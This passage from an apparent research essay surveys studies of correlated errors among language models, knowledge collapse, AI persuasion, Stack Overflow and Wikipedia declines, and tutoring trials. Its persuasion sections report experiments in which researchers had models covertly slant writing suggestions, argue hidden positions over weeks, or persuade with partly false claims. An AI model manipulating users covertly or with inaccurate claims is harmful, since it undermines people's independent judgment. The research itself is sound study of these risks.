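| Google's Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The small open models, Gemini models, GPT, Claude and Grok together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Much larger panels do no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the votes of 32 models were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. The count depends on the panel's purpose. When they measured how well the spread of the models' votes matched the spread of human opinion, the same panels were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people.

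These results are some evidence against the idea that giving each country or party its own model would keep their beliefs distinct. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had the most similar errors, at 0.60. Models from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek were close behind, at 0.56. However, nobody had built these models to promote a national or partisan outlook, and the tasks were not political.

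Hard questions, which people also tend to get wrong, explain only part of the overlap. Kohli found that differences in difficulty accounted for 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among the leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly on the other. They also tested whether further training causes shared errors, and found that training three small models with a common method made their errors slightly less correlated. The cause of models' typical answers may therefore differ from the cause of their shared errors.

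### When all the chatbots agree

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer about searing meat might ask four more chatbots. Suppose each is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, the odds that five matching answers were right would be 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that all five give one shared answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, so that the correlation between any two chatbots' errors, r, is 0.6. The odds fall to about 5 to 1, so a unanimous answer is right 84% of the time. After hearing four more chatbots agree, the user should be only 84% confident instead of 80%, but will be almost certain if they assume the chatbots are independent.

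Kohli's panel shows the same problem in practice. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63% of the time. On the same tasks, panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. That comparison is rough because the human votes came from the same pool of labels that defined the right answers.

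Models with a higher r can still share fewer mistakes in total if they are more accurate. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and the small open models about 66%. Those figures and the correlations in the table imply that two of the leading models would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, and two of the small ones on about 16%. A majority vote of the three leading models was also right more often than one of the mixed panel of 11 (93.3% against 91.5%), although the mixed panel had more independent voices. Someone who just wants a correct answer can be better off with a few accurate systems than with many varied ones, but independence is more valuable to a society that has to notice its remaining errors.

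Changing which models are in a panel can sometimes increase both its diversity and its accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced one or two strong but redundant models in small panels with models that scored lower individually. The panels' diversity, measured by how widely the models' errors differed, rose by 25–56%, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

An average correlation between pairs also can't show how often every system fails at once. If three systems are each wrong on half of all questions, and r = 0 for every pair, all three could be wrong together on anything from none of the questions to a quarter of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures joint failures directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted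 to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a faulty answer key could account for some of these failures. But where every available system is wrong, asking another one can't reveal the error, so somebody has to check the answer independently.

### Would several models slow the collapse?

Sparse connections between researchers can preserve useful disagreement, as in the Zollman effect, and keeping AI models separate might do the same. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested this with models that learn from one another's writing. They defined knowledge collapse as a decline towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas, and measured it by how well the models predict real text.

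Hodel and West started with 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and randomly divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among them. Each copy trained on its own portion and then wrote continuations of passages from it. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, then divided it equally among them as training text for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds, testing each model after every round on Wikipedia text that none of them had trained on.

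A single model did best at first because it trained on all the original text, while the models in a group each trained on a share of it. It also deteriorated fastest. It had the best average over the first two or three rounds, but a group of four had the best average over all ten. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text to learn from, and then it improved. With models almost three times as large and more text, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. No larger group was tested, so the best number could be higher.

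Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles what it already knows, and can get worse by repeating it. Text from a model with different training is more likely to contain something new. In another test, pairing models from two different families worked better than pairing two copies of the same model.

The experiment supports the claim that variety among models can slow their decline, but it is weak evidence about how many AI companies the world needs. The largest models had 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In the main experiment, machine-written text replaced all of the original after the first round. Replacing a tenth of it with real text in each round reduced the differences between the groups, though the best number of models followed a similar pattern. The source text never changed, so the models had no new facts to learn. Hodel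 and West also counted every model as fully distinct. By the voices formula, four commercial systems with r = 0.56 would count as about 1.5 voices, and it is unclear whether models this similar would slow one another's decline as much.

### Settled facts and open questions

The evidence supports one part of the narrowing view, that different companies' models are far from independent, especially the most accurate ones. It doesn't yet show how much of their agreement is on open questions, where agreement could do harm. GPT-5's answers may contain fewer distinct claims than web search results because they leave out myths about searing meat, or because they leave out minority positions in unresolved disputes. Wright and colleagues included both controversial and uncontroversial topics, but their overall figures combine the two.

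The studies of shared errors use questions with accepted answers, so they can detect harmful agreement only on settled questions. The work on climate and poverty is the best evidence that AI systems give similar answers to open questions, but it covers only those two problems. In a more informative test, specialists would take the claims that appear in search results but not in chatbots' answers and sort them into errors, established facts and disputed positions. The specialists could misjudge some claims, just as most doctors in 1975 would have classified the claim that bacteria cause stomach ulcers as an error.

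## Do people believe what AI teaches them, and pass it on?

Similar answers from AI systems can make a society's beliefs more alike only if people adopt those answers, keep them and pass them on. Losses compound across these steps. If half the people who hear an answer believe it, and 40% of those still believe it a year later, only a fifth of the original audience is left to pass it on.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

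People can pick up an opinion from an AI without asking for one. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for how to continue their text. Hidden instructions slanted the suggestions toward either a positive or a negative answer.

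People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone, according to 500 independent judges who labelled the sentences. Their own views also moved, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistants shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the writers' views by about 0.2. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers normally differ.)

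Haste explains only part of this effect. People who finished within 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's side, but those who took four to six minutes still leaned that way. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Few people noticed the slant, and only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

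The same group, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026 (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without one. Reading the same arguments as a list shifted views less. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words moved towards the assistant's position.

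In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. Opinions again shifted towards the assistant's side, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

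*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, found that they stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging and developing the ones the AI offers. Suggestions might therefore have an effect even when people reject them, because someone who rejects three arguments for standardised tests has still spent time thinking about them. But the researchers made these assistants strongly one-sided to see what was possible, so ordinary writing tools probably shift opinions less.

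### Conversations meant to persuade

AI models persuade people even more when they argue openly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The most persuasive standard model moved people by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The most effective instruction was to offer facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive.

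Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. A dominant AI teacher therefore wouldn't need much information about its learners, because giving everyone the same arguments works almost as well.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Nearly a fifth of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked were mostly false. People don't seem to filter such claims out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the speaker had made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

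In that study's experiments on political attitudes, AI shifted people's views more than any group of human persuaders did, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters shifted views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and message length to those of a human, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

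AI's ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

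So people will adopt both true and false claims from an AI that argues well. This supports the accuracy view only as far as the AI is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these trials, researchers chose the topic and paid people to spend time on it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

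For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everybody) whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and some of their members had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, a review that Velez and colleagues cite found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations in nine trials of dialogues about conspiracy theories.

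The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more chances to bring it up. Even among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

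This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change political opinions by slipping its views into unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because someone who asks whether searing seals in the juices has already raised the subject. Much therefore depends on how often people ask. In one week of September 2026, 5.75% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

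### How much is left months later

Several of these researchers questioned people again later. The table shows how much of the original effect remained.

| Study | What AI tried to change | Effect at first | Effect later | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 20% drop | About the same | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media, in a side experiment | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | 3 weeks | 60% |
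| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | Not comparable | Not comparable | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |

Human persuaders did worse than AI in the last of these studies. Their effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), also describes experiments in three countries in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences. Part of the effect lasted more than a month.

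Most of the fading seems to happen early. If the effect faded at a constant rate and 14% was left after ten months, about 82% would be left after one month, but the 2025 study found only about 40%. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a conversation produces a small change that fades slowly and a larger one that fades within weeks.

It is unclear why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better. The chatbot may have removed a person's particular reasons for the belief, leaving her no cause to return to it. But someone who changes her mind about a political issue goes back to friends and news that support her old view. If so, corrections should last longest when nobody around the learner repeats the error.

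Regular use could keep an opinion in place that would otherwise fade. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each conversation moves her by 10 points, and 40% of any shift is left a month later. Her total shift just after each conversation approaches

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

and drops to 6.7 points just before the next one. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful. Velez and colleagues looked for a build-up in seven weekly surveys and found none, although their weekly dose was tiny. Their covert effect was somewhat larger in people who had had an opening for the argument within the last day (0.099 standard deviations), which also fits quick fading. Those people may have differed from the rest in other ways, however.

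### Passing on what the AI discovered

People can pass on an AI's view without holding it. In the experiment with GPT-3, the assistants shifted people's posts more than twice as far as their opinions, and readers see only the posts. An AI's view can therefore reach people who never use AI, through writers who don't fully believe it.

The best test of transmission along a chain of people is *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether people would preserve an AI's discovery after the AI was gone. The team overlaps with the one that wrote *Machine culture*.

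The 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network, and each move won or lost points. A player who avoids losses can earn up to 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. A player who first accepts three losses of 50 points can reach moves worth 400:

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

People dislike early losses. Only one of the 600 participants in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy. A learning program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

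The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were copies of the program. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five random players from the previous generation and chose one to watch. They repeated that player's moves, then tried the same network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

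In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, people in every later generation used the better strategy. In the other six, people learned it from the machines but their successors lost it. Many players understood the strategy, and between about 30% and 50% in each generation described it in their own words. Still, the lead that populations that began with machines had over all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation to learn from the machines to 229 three generations later.

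Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the losses to imperfect copying and to chance in small groups. Suppose only one of eight players has mastered the strategy. Each learner in the next generation has a five-in-eight chance of seeing her score. In the experiment, about 87% of learners chose to watch the highest scorer they saw. If we assume that 30% of those who watch her master the strategy, each learner has a 16% chance of acquiring it, and there is a 24% chance that none of the eight does. If ten of 80 players had mastered it, which is the same share, the chance of losing it would be practically zero. Henrich used the same effect of population size to explain why the Tasmanians lost tools.

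The experiment's small populations and the AI's removal after one generation made strategies harder to pass on. Real populations are much larger, and a chatbot normally remains available, so its users' children can ask it again. But the experiment also made strategies easier to pass on by letting every player see who scored best. In the researchers' simulations, strategies failed to spread or last when learners couldn't tell good performers from bad ones. Pilot experiments also showed that people couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves.

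People should therefore be far more likely to keep passing on a method with visible results, such as a faster way to write software, than a claim with none, such as the truth about searing. The experiment tested a skill in a game, and it is still unknown whether factual or political beliefs from AI would last as long when passed from person to person.

### Why similar writing doesn't mean similar beliefs

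*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) found that language models make the writing they polish more uniform. This may not mean that whole populations are starting to think alike. The study also measured how much the complexity of writing varied from month to month in Reddit stories, local American news articles and abstracts of computer science papers.

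Variation fell among the stories, the abstracts and the news articles after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had already been falling among the abstracts, but it fell nearly three times as fast after the release. Greater use of AI predicted later drops in variation among the stories and the abstracts, but not among the news articles, perhaps because editors already impose a common style. These are correlations over time, but the polishing experiment, in which three language models rewrote 2,000 stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT, also supports the conclusion that AI use reduces variation.

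Polishing hardly changed the meaning of the texts. On a scale where 1 means identical, 87% of the similarity scores between original and polished texts were above 0.95. Style can therefore become more uniform while belief diversity, D, stays the same.

The study also shows that writing style can be a misleading guide to belief. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' traits, including their party, from their texts. After the researchers polished the texts with a language model, the programs were less accurate and more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats. The texts had already been written, so the polishing did not change anyone's politics. Someone judging the country's politics from the polished texts would have wrongly concluded that it had moved to the left.

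The study doesn't prove that beliefs stayed varied, either. It measured meaning by comparing each text with its own rewritten version, not with what other people wrote. Such scores can also miss a small change that reverses a claim, such as a lost "not". And polishing a finished text differs from suggesting what to say next, which the experiments with opinionated assistants found does change what people argue. Researchers who want to track beliefs through writing therefore need to record the claims people make as well as how they phrase them.

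### When a government changed the textbook

The best evidence of how one teacher can affect a whole generation's beliefs predates chatbots. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new senior high school curriculum, including new politics textbooks, one group of provinces at a time. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this timetable as a natural experiment, because in each province students who started just before the change studied the old books and those who started just after studied the new ones.

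Students who start a year apart may differ for other reasons, so the researchers compared the change in each province that switched textbooks with the change over the same years in provinces that had not. For example, if trust in officials rose by 5 points between two year groups where the books changed and by 2 points where they didn't, the researchers would attribute the extra 3 points to the new books. They surveyed about 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from all over the country, who had already left school.

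Many of the beliefs the government wanted to change did change. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their views on the environment and ethnic minorities did not change as the government had intended, and the evidence on their behaviour was mixed. Some students may have answered political questions cautiously, but students who had used the old books had the same reason for caution.

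One-to-many teaching can therefore shift a generation's political beliefs for at least a few years, though not on every subject the teacher chooses. The students had to study the books for years and pass exams on them, which is much more exposure than the passing remarks about basic income provided. A chatbot that schools require pupils to use would be more like the Chinese case than one that adults consult when they like. The main results are also about average beliefs, which can shift without people becoming more alike.

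### The missing study

None of this research tracks the beliefs of heavy and light AI users over several years. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, about both settled facts and open disputes, and measure how much beliefs vary within and between groups. They would also have to ask where people learned their answers and whom they had told.

Heavy users probably differ from light users in age, education and curiosity, so researchers who simply compared the two groups could mistake the effects of those differences for effects of AI. They could reduce this problem by giving a random half of the participants free access to a better chatbot. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as theirs, a similar study would need roughly 5,600 people still answering at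 the end, and probably more if it lasted several years.

Another difficulty is that the more people pass on what they learn from AI, the more a comparison of heavy and light users would understate its effect. If AI moved heavy users' beliefs by 10 points, and heavy users then moved light users' beliefs by 6 points through conversation, the comparison would show a difference of only 4 points, although the whole population had moved. Researchers could avoid this by comparing whole schools or towns that adopt the same AI at different times, as the Chinese provinces did with their textbooks.

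## Do people still produce new knowledge?

In the models of free-riding, people who can get answers from an AI investigate less themselves, so a society's shared knowledge shrinks or goes out of date. Whether this happens depends on how much human effort falls and whether anything replaces it. Researchers can't observe effort directly, so they have mostly counted public posts and tested what students can do by themselves.

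### Questions that programmers stopped asking in public

When someone answers a programmer's question on Stack Overflow, anyone who later has the same problem can read the answer. Weekly posts on the site were already falling before ChatGPT, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then fell to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate the effect of ChatGPT from a decline that had already begun. Two of the sites were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were for advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by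 about 25% by the end of that period. The true effect may be larger, because some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too.

These figures combine questions and answers. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. Technology companies were also laying off programmers at the time, which could have reduced posting on Stack Overflow more than on a mathematics site. But layoffs don't easily explain why posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training text.

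One might hope that only trivial posts disappeared. However, readers' votes on posts showed no change in average quality. Posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, compared with just over a fifth for people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts and about 15% for those with more than 100. The more experienced groups cut back mainly on answers. (Another study, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite, did find a sharp fall among new users.)

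The total decline has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, there were about 80% fewer questions than the trend before ChatGPT predicted. This estimate doesn't use a comparison site, and it extends a two-year trend by three years. A good comparison is no longer possible because capable chatbots are now available almost everywhere and have become good at mathematics.

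Han and colleagues also had a language model sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The number of advanced questions may still have fallen. If Python questions also fell by 80%, people now ask 20 for every 100 that the old trend predicted. About 11 of those 20 are advanced, compared with the expected 15, and only about one is basic. The difficulty categories are also rather fuzzy, since four trained human judges all agreed on only 124 of 324 questions.

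Easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that already had plenty of posts, roughly as would be expected if people were just avoiding repetition. Another question about loops in Python adds little to what programmers know, so the loss of advanced questions and experienced people's answers matters more.

### Less effort, or effort that nobody else can see?

A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow may think just as hard about her problem. Kallel and El Louadi say the central empirical difficulty is distinguishing a real loss of shared knowledge from a move to places that researchers can't see. If people stop investigating, there is less new knowledge for anyone. If they investigate in private chats, they still produce knowledge, but other programmers can't read it, while the AI company may be able to train on it. Coding assistants that run a program after changing it can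 also record whether the fix worked.

Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, looked for such a change on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, by tracking about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025. Before mid-2022, developers who produced more than usual in a quarter also tended to participate more in public discussion, for instance by reviewing other people's code. Afterwards, that link was about 44% weaker. Among 237 developers who also answered a survey, the change followed each developer's adoption of AI and was larger for heavier users. It was also larger for requests for help than for first contact with strangers, which is harder for AI to replace.

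This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because developers adopted AI at different times. But the link could weaken without any drop in discussion, for example if AI let a developer write twice as much code while she discussed her work as much as before. A freelancer's public activity also leaves out whatever she discusses with clients by email or in private channels.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

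The evidence from Wikipedia is less alarming so far. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 25 years of the English edition. Monthly edits to articles have fallen by about 55% since peaking around 2007, and the number of people making them has fallen by about 69%, but most of the decline happened long before chatbots.

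They then tested whether ChatGPT changed the balance between writing articles and discussing them or setting policy. Relative to article edits, edits to policy pages dropped by 22% when ChatGPT came out, edits to the discussions of those pages dropped by 25%, and edits to the discussion pages of articles rose by 11%. The long-term trends in edits didn't change afterwards. Because article edits were the comparison, the study can't show whether ChatGPT reduced article writing. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared language editions with and without access to ChatGPT and found no significant change in the number of editors in most of them.

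A narrower comparison did find an effect on readers. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 to write encyclopedia entries on the subjects of popular, recently created articles, then compared the articles it could imitate closely with those it couldn't. In the first six months of an article's life, those it could imitate received about 29,000 fewer views a month relative to the others after ChatGPT's release, and about seven fewer edits, though the evidence on edits was weak. Much of the gap arose because activity rose on the hard-to-imitate articles and hardly changed on the others. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, so the hard-to-imitate articles may have covered more recent news.

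The best evidence on readers concerns Google's AI-written overviews, which American users began to see by default in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) matched about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the German or French articles on the same subjects. Google did not yet show overviews by default in most places where people read the German and French editions. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German ones and by 4.8% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw an overview was probably larger. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of such referrals as a measure.

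Causes other than AI are also reducing Wikipedia's readership. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, a figure that Pew Research Center repeats. The foundation blamed both AI answers and social video, according to Digital Watch's *Wikipedia faces traffic decline as AI and social video reshape online search*. An essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, cites an outside estimate that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. It argues that younger people had already turned from articles to short fragments, and that AI sped up the decline but didn't cause it.

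Having fewer readers doesn't directly reduce the knowledge on Wikipedia, but it could do harm some years later if new editors come from among those readers. In March 2026, the editors of the English edition decided to bar text written by language models. If they can enforce this, Wikipedia will remain a source of human-written text, though its writers may have learned some of their facts from AI.

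### What students can do when the AI is gone

A pupil who solves a standard equation adds nothing to what mathematicians know. But society will need some of today's pupils to make discoveries later, and they may be less able to if AI does their exercises for them.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, then pupils practised it and took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some pupils had only their notes and textbook, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% better in practice than those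 without AI, and about the same in the exam.

Practice scores alone would therefore have been badly misleading. The exam shows that the ordinary chatbot had partly replaced learning, but not whether hints alone made the difference, because the safeguarded version also received the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from teachers. The ordinary chatbot had to solve the problems itself and often got them wrong. A cleaner design would give both versions the correct solutions and vary only whether they reveal them.

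Adults can have the same problem at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. Some who asked the assistant for explanations did well on the quiz, but they chose to use it that way, so they may already have been keener to learn.

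Several trials of AI tutors have found gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reported a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class that used modern teaching methods. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. As in Turkey, teachers had given the tutor worked solutions and instructed it to take students through one step at a time. The students took a test straight after each lesson, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered months later.

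Other trials combined AI with human teachers. De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank studied an after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). After six weeks, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on tests than pupils outside the programme. But those pupils had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of more teaching. A 2025 trial in British schools by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi avoided this problem by giving both groups tutoring. Human tutors wrote their own messages to one group, and checked and sent an AI's messages to the other. Pupils who received the AI's messages solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time, compared with 61% for those who received the tutors' own. The trial was small, so the difference is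 uncertain.

Only some of these designs can show whether AI helps students learn or replaces their learning. To do so, a trial has to remove the AI before the test and compare students who spend similar time on the same material. Ideally, it would test them again months later. The Turkish trial meets the first two conditions. It shows that an ordinary chatbot can replace learning and that a version with safeguards can avoid most of that harm, but not that AI made the pupils learn more. The free-riding models assume that AI use replaces learning, which seems right for a chatbot that hands over answers and wrong for a good tutor. Outside a trial, the effect on learning depends on whether people choose the chatbot or the tutor when both are available and one takes less effort.

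### Who will become an expert?

Even good tutors can't sustain a field's knowledge if nobody wants to enter the field. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

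These responses are an early warning, not a count of people who left. Mathematicians who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, and people often stay in careers they have thought of leaving. Some who leave academic mathematics may do mathematics elsewhere, including at AI companies. Still, the respondents had already spent years training, so one would expect AI to affect their effort least.

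The survey also bears on one objection to the collapse models, that experienced people will maintain a field's knowledge for the sake of their apprentices. They have this reason only while the field has apprentices. If 70% of a field's young researchers became less likely to stay and half of those left, the next generation would be about a third smaller, even before counting students who never entered the field.

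The signs are weaker in programming. Han and colleagues suggest that beginners are losing the easy public questions that used to bring them into the community. They also found that the extra pay for knowing a particular language fell more for junior than for senior developers in 11 of 17 languages. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin would give at least 11 heads about one time in six, so this result alone is not much evidence.

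### When the AI makes the discovery

Fewer human mathematicians would not necessarily mean less new mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He guided the approach at first, but Claude was well ahead of him by the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct.

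The basic collapse models assume that an AI can only pass on what people have found out. Kallel and El Louadi drop this assumption by adding a term for the AI's own discoveries:

next G = (1 − δ) × G + λ × E + γ × A

G is the stock of general knowledge, and δ is the share of it that is lost or goes out of date each period. E is human effort, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds. A is the AI's output, and γ is how much of that output becomes general knowledge. Suppose G is 80, and each period a tenth of it is lost and people add 8 units, so it stays at 80. If AI then halves what people add and adds nothing itself (γ = 0), G falls towards 40. If the AI adds 4 units, G stays at 80, and if it adds more, G rises.

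MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), which summarizes the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, reports that public knowledge will still erode unless the AI's own contributions are very strong. AI's contributions to mathematics are now plainly that strong. A proved theorem also never becomes false, so δ can be close to zero. So the prediction that knowledge will vanish when people stop working no longer holds for theorems.

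Computer checking makes this possible, because an AI can try millions of arguments and discard every one that fails without waiting for a person to judge it. The same applies, less completely, to software with good tests.

However, people can have a correct proof without understanding it. If "general knowledge" means what people can use to make sense of a new problem, they still have to study the proof and extract its ideas. A 76,000-line version, which appeared five days after the first, makes this more feasible, but somebody must want to do it. People can also fail to keep what an AI finds, as some groups did in the network game experiment.

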